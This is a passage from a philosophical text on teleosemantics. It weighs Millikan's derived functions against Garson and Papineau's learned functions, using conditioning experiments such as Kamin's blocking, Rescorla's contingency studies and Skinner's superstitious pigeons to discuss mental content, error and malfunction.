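This is possible because many evolved mechanisms have what Millikan calls relational functions. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan compares these mechanisms to a copying machine, which is supposed to produce whatever pattern matches the page in its feeder. If the page is a new drawing, the machine is supposed to reproduce it, even if no copying machine has ever produced that pattern before.

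A chameleon's skin works in a similar way, if we assume that its colour changes are for camouflage. Natural selection favoured the pigment mechanism because it hid the animal from predators by matching its skin to the background. If a chameleon now sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors ever met, the mechanism is supposed to produce that yellow. The new skin colour in turn has the function of hiding the chameleon, even though only the mechanism has a history of selection.

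| Mechanism | What it evolved to produce, and why | Present circumstances | Derived function of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's pigment mechanism | A colour that matches the background, to hide the animal | A new shade of yellow | Hiding the animal against that yellow |
| Bee's dance mechanism | A dance that corresponds to the location of nectar, to send other bees there | Nectar to the southeast | Sending bees southeast |
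| Duckling's imprinting mechanism | A memory of its mother's appearance, so that it can recognise her | This particular mother | Recognising this mother |

The bee's dance shows how derived functions can give content to something new. A worker bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the form of the dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees respond by flying to the place that corresponds to the dance. Even if no bee has danced for that exact place before, the dance has the function of sending bees there and is correct only if the place has nectar, because the same rule connected dances to places when earlier bees' dances succeeded.

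The rule comes from what most of those successes had in common, so lucky accidents don't affect it. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan imagines bees that set off for an empty spot and find nectar because the wind blows them off course. The dance is still false, and would be even if a few ancestral bees had been lucky in the same way.

Roloff sets three conditions for an item to have a derived function. The mechanism that made the item must itself have the function of producing a certain effect. It must produce that effect by making the item. And it must have made the item in roughly the way that such mechanisms did when they succeeded in the past. The item inherits only those functions of the mechanism that come after the item in the causal chain. For example, a bee's brain produces a dance, the dance sends out other bees, and those bees bring back nectar, so the dance has the functions of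 sending out bees and bringing in nectar.

A brand-new item can have an evolved function, as everyday examples from the body show. Millikan describes identical twins, one a violinist with calluses on the fingertips of the left hand and the other a clarinetist with a callus on the right thumb. Their genes contain the same arrangement for thickening skin where it gets rubbed, yet the resulting calluses protect different parts of the hand.

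In a 2019 book that Roloff quotes, Garson complains that derived functions are a "cumbersome" way of bringing back items that the main theory left out. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the main theory. Saying that this skin colour has the function of hiding the chameleon against a yellow background only describes the pigment mechanism's function with the actual background filled in. If mechanisms can have relational functions, derived functions follow. This reply is convincing, and Garson's own theory will also need such descriptions, since learning could presumably select a pathway for producing whatever response suits the circumstances.

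### A concept of toothpicks

Millikan extends the idea from dances to human thought. People are born with ways of forming concepts from experience, and of forming beliefs and desires with those concepts. The concepts a person forms may therefore have functions that nothing has had before. Kingsbury (2006), in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, defends this as an answer to the problem of novel mental states.

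Roloff illustrates derived functions with the concept of democracy. Suppose people have an evolved mechanism whose function is to produce a concept of whatever they have just come across, so that they can collect and store information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism is supposed to produce a concept for collecting information about democracy, and the new concept has the derived function of collecting that information. A child who comes across toothpicks could get a concept with a derived function in the same way, without being rewarded for using it.

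Garson thinks that the bee's dance is a poor model for this. A bee can indicate new places by varying the angle and length of its dance, but all its dances are about nectar, and no rearrangement of the parts would produce one about communism. Roloff answers that this limit is specific to bees, and that a mechanism for forming concepts could be far more flexible and give rise to correspondingly more varied derived functions.

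The main advantage of this account is that it covers learning that involves no selection. When someone reads that Paris is the capital of France, they form the belief using a system that presumably evolved to produce true beliefs, partly by relying on what other people say. The new belief can get its function from that system even if the person never considered an alternative and never benefits from the belief.

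The weakness is that we know much less about how people form concepts than about how skin matches a background. We can say exactly what it is for two colours to match. But a child who comes across a toothpick at the dinner table also comes across a thin piece of wood, something pointed and something her father is holding. Saying that the mechanism should produce a concept of "whatever she came across" does not settle which of these the concept is of. We can't say that it should be a concept of the thing it represents, because the theory is trying to explain representation.

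Millikan accepts that we don't yet know much about the general principles of conceptual development. This is a fair answer to the charge that her theory is incomplete, but it means that derived functions explain how a new concept can have a function and don't yet explain which function it has. To explain that, Millikan may have to look at how the child used the concept and what happened as a result. If the mechanism evolved to keep concepts that prove useful and adjust those that don't, the child's own learning would help to determine the concept's content, even though its function was derived.

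### Cases where the accounts disagree

Garson and Papineau hold that only some learning creates functions. When classical conditioning teaches a dog to expect food after a bell, the new connection between neurons can represent that food follows bells. But the connection forms because the neurons were active together, so it has not been selected for an effect. They therefore say it has a derived function, which comes from an evolved mechanism for representing whatever regularities an animal's surroundings contain.

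This concession makes it reasonable to ask whether operant conditioning needs different treatment. The brain mechanisms behind it also evolved, so the habits they produce could have derived functions. Garson and Papineau agree that this is true of every familiar case of selection within one animal. They answer with an example in which learning rewards something that, in their view, the evolved mechanism was not for.

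When an animal's behaviour leads to something biologically rewarding, such as food, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the synapses involved. Amphetamines, alcohol and nicotine cause a large release of dopamine without any such reward, and so strengthen the behaviour that led to taking them. Garson and Papineau say that the strengthened pathways acquire the function of making the person seek the drug. They deny that this function derives from the normal conditioning system, because the drug bypasses the way that system usually works.

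Roloff argues that they overlook part of Millikan's definition. Millikan allows a mechanism to give its products derived functions even when it works in only approximately the normal way, so that false beliefs can still count as beliefs. In the drug case, dopamine strengthens the synapses as it usually does, and only the cause of its release is unusual. So the strengthened pathways do have derived functions.

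Roloff is probably right, though Millikan says that the process need only approximate the normal one "in some undefined degree", so the point is open to dispute. But the reply does not show that the two accounts agree about *which* function the pathways have. If the conditioning system evolved to make animals repeat behaviour that brings biological rewards, then smoking has the derived function of bringing such a reward, and always fails to do so. If learning itself confers the function, smoking has the function of supplying nicotine, and nearly always succeeds. On Papineau's theory, this difference affects what the smoker wants. People usually say that smokers want cigarettes and get what they want when they smoke one, which favours the function that learning confers.

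A defender of derived functions could instead say that the conditioning system evolved to make animals seek more of whatever released dopamine. Smoking would then have the derived function of supplying nicotine. But the things that released dopamine in our ancestors were mostly good for them, so natural selection may not settle which description is right, any more than it settled what the bacteria's magnets indicate. The smoker's own history distinguishes the two possibilities, because cigarettes have repeatedly brought nicotine and no nourishment.

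Other cases favour derived functions. Suppose a feeder runs on a timer, and grain happens to arrive several times just after a pigeon has turned round. The pigeon starts turning more often. Turning has never produced grain, so learning cannot have selected it for that effect. On an account that relies only on learned functions, turning is therefore not for getting grain. But the conditioning system has worked much as usual, by strengthening behaviour that came just before food, so turning can have the derived function of bringing food even though it never does. This is the better result if we want to say that the pigeon is making a mistake.

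The two views would disagree most sharply about a learner with no evolved mechanism. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules form an exact double of a person by chance. Because the double has the wrong kind of history, its heart has no function, and neither does its scratching when it itches. Suppose the double then learns to press a lever for food. If learning can create functions, the pressing soon has the function of getting food. Anyone who relies on derived functions alone must say that the pressing has no function, however long the double lives. Millikan need not say this, because her definition also covers copies, and the later presses might count as copies of the earlier ones.

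Millikan denies that imaginary doubles are a fair test. She wants to find out what functions are in the actual world, as a chemist finds out what water is, so ordinary judgements about impossible coincidences carry little weight. But learning without an evolved mechanism is no longer confined to thought experiments. Engineers now train artificial networks, though whether that training is a kind of selection is a separate question.

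## What experiments on conditioning show

Dretske and Papineau both simplify how learning works. Dretske describes an indicator gaining control of a movement because of what it indicates, while Papineau describes a behaviour spreading because of what it brings about. Whether real animals learn in either way is an empirical question. Most of the psychologists who ran the relevant experiments had no interest in mental content, so we usually have to infer what their results imply for the two accounts.

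### Indicators in a sea slug

Lockery and Stich checked Dretske's account against what neurobiologists knew in 1989. The account requires inner states that indicate things, parts of the nervous system that produce particular movements, and a process that selectively connects them. Neurobiologists had good evidence for the first two. Neurons involved in touch and vision respond to particular stimuli, and stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can produce a scratch or a blink.

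Richardson describes a good example of an indicator in owls, which locate a sound by differences in its timing and loudness between the two ears. Some neurons in the owl's midbrain fire only when a sound comes from one region of space, and they send signals to an area that helps turn the head. Sounds from at least two directions can produce the same difference between the ears, and people sometimes hear a sound in front of them as coming from behind. Richardson suggests that this ambiguity might make misrepresentation possible. But these neurons support Dretske's account of recruitment only if learning gave them control over the head's movements, and recording when they fire can't show that.

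Little was known in 1989 about the neurons behind operant conditioning, so Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning. They argue that the difference doesn't matter for Dretske's purposes. In both kinds of conditioning, many indicators could have gained control of a movement, and the one that gains it indicates the stimulus correlated with reinforcement.

Their main example is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons, each responding to touch on a particular part of the siphon, connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw its gill much more strongly. If an experimenter repeatedly pairs activity in one sensory neuron with a tail shock, that neuron's connection to the motor neurons strengthens, but an unpaired neuron's connection does not.

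The learning strengthens a connection that was already there, whereas an electrician who wires a thermostat to a furnace makes a new one. Lockery and Stich think this makes no difference to Dretske's account, as long as we have to mention what the neuron indicates to explain why *its* connection became stronger.

The sea slug's conditioned gill withdrawal fits Dretske's account better than Papineau's. The shocks came whether or not the slug withdrew its gill, so learning did not select the stronger withdrawal for its effects. A later experiment with sea slugs fits Papineau's account better. In 2002 Björn Brembs and colleagues rewarded *Aplysia* for making feeding movements and found that B51, a neuron involved in those movements, became easier to excite. The movements became more frequent because of their consequences, as Papineau's account requires. But no outside stimulus signalled when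 a movement would be rewarded, so there was no indicator of such a stimulus for learning to recruit.

Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits the neurobiology fairly well, but they object to the contents it assigns. Some of the monarch butterflies that the bird avoids have not stored the noxious substance. Only the noxious ones explain why the bird learned to avoid monarchs, so by Dretske's reasoning its inner state should represent *noxious monarch*. Similarly, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses when a light is on, its state should represent only the flashes that go with food. Lockery and Stich find this implausible. They think the rat learns about the light in general, since nothing in the rat distinguishes the rewarded flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing on both.

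But if we include all the flashes because the rat can't tell them apart, we have the same reason to include viceroys, which the bird can't tell from monarchs. The bird's state would then represent everything that triggers it and could never be false.

Papineau can answer this dilemma by saying that the rat's state means *pressing will bring food* and is false at the flashes when no food comes. The rat still presses at those flashes because it cannot tell them from the others, and a false belief explains behaviour just as well as a true one.

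The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle also thinks that the notion of function Dretske implicitly relies on does not fit the data on operant conditioning. She thinks we can repair it using what is known about how learning changes the brain. She concludes that to explain behaviour we need to know only which conditions in the world were paired with activity in a neural circuit, as picked out by the animal's goals, and what movement those conditions trigger.

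This is close to Hofmann and Schulte's view that the real structuring causes are facts about what occurred together. It also removes the need to say what a state indicates in general. But experiments on conditioning show that pairing is not enough for learning.

### Pairing and probability

Psychologists traditionally thought that classical conditioning depends on how often a signal and an outcome occur together. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether it depends instead on contingency. The contingency between a tone and a shock is the probability of a shock when the tone is on minus its probability when the tone is off.

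Rescorla trained 24 rats to press a bar for food, then took the bar away. In each of five daily sessions, which lasted two hours, every rat heard twelve two-minute tones. There were three groups of eight:

- Group R-1 received 12 brief shocks per session at random times, regardless of the tones.
- Group G received only those shocks that happened to fall during a tone, an average of 2.4 per session.
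- Group R-2 also received an average of 2.4 shocks per session, but at random times.

Groups R-1 and G therefore received the same average number of shocks during tones, while G and R-2 received the same average number overall. Rescorla then returned the bar and measured fear by how much the tone reduced pressing. He divided the rate of pressing during the tone by the sum of that rate and the rate just before it, so 0.5 means the tone made no difference and 0 means the rat stopped pressing completely. The tone sharply reduced pressing in group G but had little effect on the other two groups.

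A second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups. Rescorla varied the probability of a shock in each two-minute period from 0 to 0.4, setting it separately for periods with and without the tone. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 0.1 chance of a shock during the tone and none at other times became considerably more afraid of it than rats with a 0.4 chance in both periods, even though they could expect only about 6 shocks during the 60 tones they heard, compared with about 24 for the other group.

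Hardcastle's account would therefore have to cover what happens when a circuit is inactive, as well as what is paired with its activity. The results support Dretske in one way, because the rats learned only when the tone carried information about the shocks. But a tone that comes with a shock one time in ten does not guarantee a shock. If the rat's inner state represents *a shock is coming*, learning recruited it even though it did not indicate this in Dretske's strict sense. If it represents *the tone is on*, it did indicate that, but the rats in R-1 and R-2 presumably had states that indicated the tone just as well, and those states gained no control over anything.

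On the weaker notion of indication, a state need only make something more probable. This would explain why the tone frightened group G and not the others, but it would still not be enough to explain recruitment.

### The redundant light

Psychologists had often assumed that what an animal has learned about one signal does not affect what it learns about another. A course text, *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning*, calls this the assumption of independence and notes that Pavlov had already found exceptions. Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967) showed that the assumption can fail completely.

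Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a shock. Kamin tested each group of 8 to 20 rats on the light alone, using nearly the same measure as Rescorla.

| Group | First training | Second training | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Light and noise together, 8 trials | None | 0.05 |
| B | Noise, 16 trials | Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
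| 2-B | Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |
| A | Light and noise together, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |

The rats in group G almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Group B had the same eight trials with the light, all ending in a shock, but reacted to the light no more than group 2-B, which had never encountered it. Kamin calls this effect blocking. He also got it when he reversed the roles of light and noise. Group A had the same training as group B in a different order and did learn something about the light, although the four-day delay before the test weakened its response.

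Kamin first suspected that the noise had captured the rats' attention and kept them from noticing the light. But when the light first joined the noise, the median ratio for 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, which shows that the light had some effect. When the light meant that no shock was coming, rats began to treat the combination differently from the noise after a single trial. They could learn about the light when it gave them new information, but for group B it was redundant because the noise already predicted the shock.

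Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that makes this idea precise. It gives each signal an associative strength, *V*, which changes on every trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α depends on how noticeable the signal is, β depends on the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. The difference in the brackets represents how surprising the outcome is. Suppose that αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1, and that the noise occurs alone:

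- On trial 1, *V* rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, to 0.2.
- On trial 2, it rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, to 0.36.
- On trial 3, it rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.128, to 0.488.

After 16 trials the noise has a strength of about 0.97. If the light then joins it for eight trials, and αβ is the same for both, the light ends up with a strength of about 0.014. If both start from zero, as in group G, the light reaches about 0.49. Once the noise has a strength of 1, a new signal paired with it gains no strength, however reliably the shock follows.

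The rule can also explain Rescorla's results if we count the box itself as a signal. Shocks that come without the tone make the rat afraid of the box. The box is still there when the tone sounds, so shocks during the tone surprise the rat less and add less to its fear of the tone.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an expected outcome loses its power to produce learning. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish such models from others that explain blocking by a loss in the signal's effectiveness. A 2013 experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues gives some support to the role of surprise. They trained rats to expect a reward after one signal, then added a redundant signal. When the expected reward arrived, they stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, which normally respond strongly to unexpected rewards. The rats learned about the redundant signal, which blocking would normally prevent.

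Blocking, which Kamin described two decades before *Explaining Behavior*, causes a problem for the book's account of recruitment. The rats in groups B and G presumably had similar inner states that indicated the light equally well. The light was also an equally reliable sign of shock in both groups, since every trial with it ended in one. But the state gained control over the rats' behavior only in group G, so indication alone cannot explain recruitment. The effect is not limited to classical conditioning, since Kamin mentions that H. M. Jenkins found something very similar in pigeons working for food.

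Dretske can reasonably reply that learning may have recruited the rats' response to the noise because of what it indicated, even though another indicator would have done as well. Similarly, a firm with one vacancy may hire someone for her ability and then turn away an equally able candidate. Blocking shows that indication is not sufficient for recruitment, but Dretske need not claim that it is. However, his structuring explanation must include what the animal already expects. Two rats may then have equally good indicators of the light, but only one rat's indicator may represent it, because the rats learned about their signals in a different order.

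*Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives a more natural example. A squirrel learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a certain tree during a season when the tree has no smell. Later the tree also has an odour, but the squirrel still relies on its shape. If it then smells the odour with no tree in sight, it does not look for fruit. The squirrel had repeatedly smelled the odour near fruit, and the odour would have been a useful sign, but the squirrel never learned to use it.

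Blocking may help Garson and Papineau say which items belong to a population of rivals. Signals that occur together, or the neural connections that respond to them, seem to compete, because what one gains leaves less for the others. However, this would make them rivals in predicting an outcome, which is different from being rivals in causing one.

Blocking may not be robust. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. In the published discussion *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Jonathon Crystal cites these failures as a challenge to a core finding. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) replies that the experiments may have failed because of their choice of stimuli, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure. The effect can also be small in people. In one experiment in *Excessive teleological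 thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, participants estimated how likely various cues were to produce an allergy, and the average was 0.55 for blocked cues and 0.61 for comparison cues.

Blocked animals may also learn more than they show. Kamin found that blocking persisted even when he later taught rats that the noise was harmless. But in 1999 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported that, after extensive training of this kind, rats showed fear of the blocked signal. If that is right, group B may have learned about the light without acting on it.

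These findings matter more to psychologists looking for a general rule than to the argument against Dretske. That argument requires only some cases in which a reliable indicator fails to gain control of behaviour because the animal already expects the outcome. Recovered fear doesn't remove the difficulty either, because Dretske holds that a state must control behaviour to acquire its function.

### Sweetness, food and nutrition

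Papineau avoids this difficulty by looking at effects, but a piece of behaviour usually has several. When two effects always occur together, it is hard to say which one a process selected for. This problem is a large part of Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's complaint about both natural selection and Skinner's theory of operant conditioning, which they discuss in parallel in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. But experimenters can separate effects that usually occur together.

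Sweet food normally provides energy, while saccharin tastes sweet and provides none. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn which way to turn in a maze to reach a saccharin solution. On Papineau's account, the function of the turn is presumably to get a sweet taste, since it can't be to get nourishment that the solution didn't provide. The rat therefore wants something sweet, and the saccharin satisfies that desire.

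On the derived-function view, the rat drinking saccharin may instead be failing. A liking for sweetness probably evolved because sweet things usually contained sugar, so the behaviour it produces could have the function of getting nutrition, which saccharin does not provide. The same disagreement arises over the smoker, but ordinary judgement is less helpful here because few people have a firm view about whether the rat has got what it wanted.

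Learning in rodents can select for something other than taste. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported that mice unable to taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues gave ordinary mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but within two days they drank almost only sugar. They had learned from what sugar does in the gut as well as from its taste.

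Papineau's preference for the most immediate effect does not fit these findings well. Taste comes before digestion, so a desire for sugar would be a desire for a sweet taste. That can't be right for mice that cannot taste sweetness, and it leaves out the effect that made ordinary mice choose sugar over the sweetener. We could say that both effects helped to establish the desire, and that its function is to produce both. But it would then be unclear whether the desire is satisfied when a mouse gets only one of them.

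Another kind of experiment tests what an animal expects from its behaviour. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while giving them another kind for free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. When the lever was available again, it delivered no food, but the rats pressed it less if the illness had followed the kind of pellet they used to press for.

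Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. The rats had never become ill after pressing, and they could not learn anything new from food during the test because none came. Their pressing must therefore have depended on some representation of the kind of pellet it used to bring. Dretske's simplest description includes only a direct connection between an indicator and a movement, which could not explain why the rats pressed less. Papineau's separation of desires from beliefs about how to satisfy them fits the result much better.

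The result also counts against the view that the rats merely wanted food or nutrition, because both kinds of pellet were food and the rats treated them differently. But it doesn't show that they wanted a particular flavour. They may have used flavour only to tell the pellets apart, just as people use the light reaching their eyes to recognise a chair. Nor does the result show exactly what the rats wanted before the illness, since the illness may have changed their desire.

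In 1992, Bernard Balleine found that rats that had pressed a lever for food when hungry did not immediately press less once they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. This suggests that the rats had to learn how good the food was when they were full, and did not want it simply as a means to relieving hunger.

With more training, the outcome may stop affecting the behaviour. Adams found in 1982 that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, when pressing seemed to have become a habit. The habit exists because pressing brought food, so on a selected-effect view it still has the function of bringing food. But it no longer seems to depend on a desire for that food. A behaviour can therefore have a learned function without an accompanying desire that has the same content. However, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that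 they had failed to find this effect of long training in people in five experiments.

### What a rat learns from being ill

Evolution also affects which signals an animal can learn about. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash of light and a click at each lick, so that the taste, light and noise occurred together. They then shocked some rats and made others ill with X-rays or a toxin. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the "bright-noisy" water, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

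The light and noise predicted illness as well as the taste did, but the rats hardly connected them with it. This differs from blocking because no earlier training had made the light and noise redundant. Rats seem to be disposed to connect illness with what they have tasted. In 1982 Gayle Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar pattern in day-old rats, which learned to connect illness with a taste, and a shock with the texture of a surface.

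These results are a problem for Dretske's 1986 argument about distal content, which needs creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. The imaginary rat in the barn learned to refuse blue grain, but a real rat would probably have had difficulty learning this from colour alone. Quail, however, can learn to avoid blue water after becoming ill, as Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues showed in 1971. If an animal can connect only certain kinds of sign with illness, its state might represent that limited range of signs rather than the toxin. Tastes and smells vary enormously, so a rat may still be able to keep learning new signs of the toxin, but only within limits that evolution has set.

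An experiment with fruit flies gives direct evidence that evolution can set such limits. In 2014 Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens reported that they had bred flies for 40 generations in conditions where either colour or smell was the more reliable guide to a good place to lay eggs. The flies evolved to learn better from whichever kind of signal had been reliable for their ancestors. Each fly still has to learn which colour or smell to avoid, so its response is not simply an instinct. But its ancestors' history helps to explain why it learned from one indicator rather than another.

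Millikan can therefore say that rats have an evolved mechanism for avoiding poisonous food, and that particular aversions get their functions from it. This helps explain the rats that X-rays made ill, whose flavoured water was harmless, so that avoiding it had never protected them from anything. If functions come only from what learning selected, their aversion cannot have the function of preventing illness, much as with superstitious behaviour. But if the aversion gets its function from the evolved mechanism, that function can be to keep the rat away from poison, and the rat is wrong about the water.

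## Whether learning sets a standard of correctness

A rat that refuses harmless water because X-rays once made it ill seems to be making a mistake. If so, it has failed to meet some standard, and its actual behaviour can't be what sets that standard. The normativity requirement is the demand that a theory of content explain such standards. Philosophers often discuss it as a single demand, but it contains three:

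- A state can be false.
- A mechanism can malfunction.
- Someone ought to believe or do something.

Error, malfunction and what people ought to do are separate matters even for a smoke detector, whose standard comes from its designers. Burnt toast can set off a detector that works perfectly, so a false alarm doesn't require a malfunction. A detector with a dead battery is malfunctioning, but if there is no fire, its silence doesn't mislead anyone. Whether people ought to leave the building depends on whether there is a fire and on the value of staying alive.

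### Norms without an "ought"

Defenders of teleosemantics accept that they have to explain falsity and malfunction, but they don't think they have to explain why anyone ought to do anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard the norms of function and content as descriptive rather than prescriptive. A descriptive norm only classifies cases. For example, a man two metres tall is above the norm for height, but he isn't doing anything wrong. A prescriptive norm entails, without further premises, that someone ought to do something. "The heart's function is to pump blood" does not entail that a particular heart ought to be pumping now, since a surgeon may have good reason to stop it for an hour. Defenders can therefore respect Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is".

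Belief may seem different. Engel, in *Belief and Normativity*, says it seems a platitude that a norm of truth governs belief, although some philosophers deny it. *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative* gives a simple and popular version of the norm, on which a person ought to believe *p* if it is true and ought not to if it is false. Taken literally, this requires everyone to believe every truth, including the exact number of crumbs on every table.

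Papineau (2013) argues in *There Are No Norms of Belief* that belief has no norms of its own. Valid prescriptions about what to believe come from moral value, personal value or possibly aesthetic value. A nurse ought to have true beliefs about the dose of a drug because a patient could otherwise die, and she ought to use a clean needle for the same reason. John McDowell, Robert Brandom and Paul Boghossian, among others, think the normativity of judgement is a problem for naturalism. Papineau replies in *Normativity and Judgement* that naturalists can accommodate it as easily as anyone else. If he is right, a theory of content has to explain what makes the nurse's belief false, and ethics can explain why its falsity matters.

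Critics think the idea of a function already contains an "ought". Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, says an item's function is what it ought to do, rather than what it does or could do. Calling its performance a success or a failure presupposes a standard, and he doubts that a history of selection provides one. Some lineages survive and others die out, but it isn't obvious that the survivors have met any standard. He quotes William James, who complained in 1890 that Darwinians treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be" in the physical world, when only some commenting intelligence could make it one.

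Defenders can say that a thing's function, unlike its accidental effects, explains why it is there. But Bauer points out that explaining something isn't enough for having a purpose. The Moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, explains the tides, but it isn't *for* making tides. He adds that the norms people follow influence what they do, whereas a norm of survival would have no influence on which lineages survive. *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), a dissertation that defends a less historical view of functions, similarly objects that one can know what served one's ancestors without knowing what one should do now.

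Papineau has an answer to James about truth, if not about "ought". A fisherman who believes that there are lobsters in a bay puts his traps there, and if his belief is true, he catches lobsters. Whether his beliefs are true therefore helps to explain when he gets what he wants, even if nobody is there to comment on them. This doesn't show that he ought to believe the truth, but a theory of content can reasonably explain what makes a belief false without saying whether anyone should hold it, just as one can explain what makes a map inaccurate without saying whether anyone should use it.

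Learning answers Bauer's complaint about influence better than evolution does. A moth that swerves when there is no bat will swerve again next time, whereas a rat whose presses stop bringing food soon presses less. Failure changes the behaviour of the animal that failed, and James allowed that the commenting intelligence might be the animal's own. However, the rat is corrected by today's missing food, not by the history that gave its pressing a function. Bauer thinks there are real norms in nature, but he counts "merely historical correction" as a sign of an ersatz one. Someone impressed by the rat's ability to correct itself could therefore base the standard of correctness on how the rat learns now, which neither Dretske nor Papineau wants to do.

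### When a learned state can be wrong

A rat's first press on a bar can't be a mistake by any learned standard, because the rat has not yet learned anything about bars. Suppose its first three presses in the light bring food, which makes a fourth more likely, but the dispenser jams before the fourth. On Papineau's account, the state that causes the fourth press is false, because the earlier food helps to explain why the rat is pressing. The rat can therefore make mistakes before it responds reliably, which may take another forty presses.

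This improves on Dretske's 1981 theory, on which a state could misrepresent only after learning had ended. As Fodor objected, nothing marks that end. A theory that relies on functions requires only that learning has begun. The beginning is vague too, because one piece of food may make pressing only slightly more frequent. But this vagueness does less harm, because it leaves unclear when a state first has content. The vagueness in the 1981 theory left unclear whether a child who called an airplane a bird was right.

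Changes in the environment raise a harder problem. Suppose an experimenter rewires the box of a fully trained rat so that pressing brings food only when the light is off. At first the rat still presses when the light is on and gets nothing. After a few hundred trials, it presses only when the light is off.

Dretske can say that the rat's inner state C meant *the light is on* all along, because C indicated the same thing when it controlled pressing as it does now that it controls keeping still. On Papineau's account, C's content changes from *pressing will bring food* to something like *pressing will not bring food*. Halfway through the retraining, both the old successes and the new ones help to explain what the rat does when C occurs, so there may be no settled answer to whether C is true. Evolutionary functions must also go through such periods, for instance while penguins' ancestors were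 losing flight, but those periods last for many generations. Learning is flexible enough that a rat might go through several in a month, so learned standards are often in transition.

### Davies's argument against malfunction

In all these cases, the rat's brain is undamaged and the fault is in the box. To test whether a learned response can malfunction, we have to suppose that the rat loses the capacity to produce it. For example, a small stroke might damage the pathway that makes a trained rat press the bar, so that the rat now only twitches when the light comes on. It is natural to say that the pathway still has the function of making the rat press the bar but can no longer perform it.

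Paul Sheldon Davies denies that selected-effect functions allow us to say this, even about hearts. Davies (2014), in a review of *Functions*, restates the main claims of his 2001 book *Norms of Nature*. He holds that the only real functions are causal-role functions, and that selected-effect theorists cannot justify talk of malfunction by their own principles. Glenn Parsons's review of *Norms of Nature* sets out the argument, which has five steps:

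1. An item can malfunction only if it has a function.
2. An item has the selected function of doing F only if it belongs to a type that selection favoured for doing F.
3. Such types are individuated by the property that selection favoured.
4. So an item that lacks this property does not belong to the type.
5. So an item that cannot do F has no function of doing F, and cannot malfunction by failing to do it.

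Defenders can't avoid the problem by making the type as broad as possible. Selection favoured the dark wings of the peppered moth because they hid moths on sooty trees. If the relevant type were simply *wing*, the pale wings that selection was eliminating would also have had the function of hiding moths on sooty trees.

Parsons thinks the argument fails at step 4. We can pick out a type by a property that some of its members lack. Selection could have favoured hearts for pumping only if many hearts helped their owners survive by pumping, but it doesn't follow that all of them did or could. A malformed heart can count as a heart because much the same genes and the same process of development produced it. This seems right, although it leaves somewhat vague when tissue is too malformed to count.

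Davies also argues that selected functions are not naturalistic, because no causal property of an item's history could produce a norm. Parsons replies that if having a function just is having a certain history, it makes no sense to ask how the history produces the function. Davies holds that we judge a heart to be malfunctioning because we have learned to expect hearts to pump. Even if this is right about hearts, a theory of content can't use it to explain how original misrepresentation is possible, because an expectation already has content.

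Davies's argument applies only partly to learned functions. It relies on the distinction between the defective heart, which may never have pumped, and the earlier hearts that did. On Garson and Papineau's theory, an item can get a function from its own past effects by outlasting its rivals. The rat's pathway is the same one that brought food before the stroke, so we can connect it with past successes without assigning it to a type. Because the pathway once had the relevant capacity, Davies would need a separate argument to show that losing the capacity removes the function. If the stroke destroys the pathway completely, however, there is nothing left to malfunction.

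A heart can be defective from birth because other hearts set its standard, but a learned habit whose only standard comes from its own successes can't be faulty from the start, although it can break later. If a defect in a pigeon's brain makes it peck at a spot that has never yielded grain, its pecking has no learned function to fail at. An artefact can have a function it could never perform. Bauer's example is the apparatus that Samuel Langley built to launch his Aerodrome. Its function was to provide the initial lift, although the laws of physics ruled this out. But Langley's intentions gave the apparatus its function, and nobody's intentions can do the same for the pigeon's pecking. To say that the pigeon has learned badly, we have to appeal to what its evolved learning mechanism was supposed to produce.

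### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes behaviour that seems to have been pointless from the start. He kept pigeons hungry, at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight, and used a clock to swing a food hopper into the cage at regular intervals, regardless of what the birds were doing. He reports that six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums. A bird typically repeated its movement five or six times in the 15 seconds between meals.

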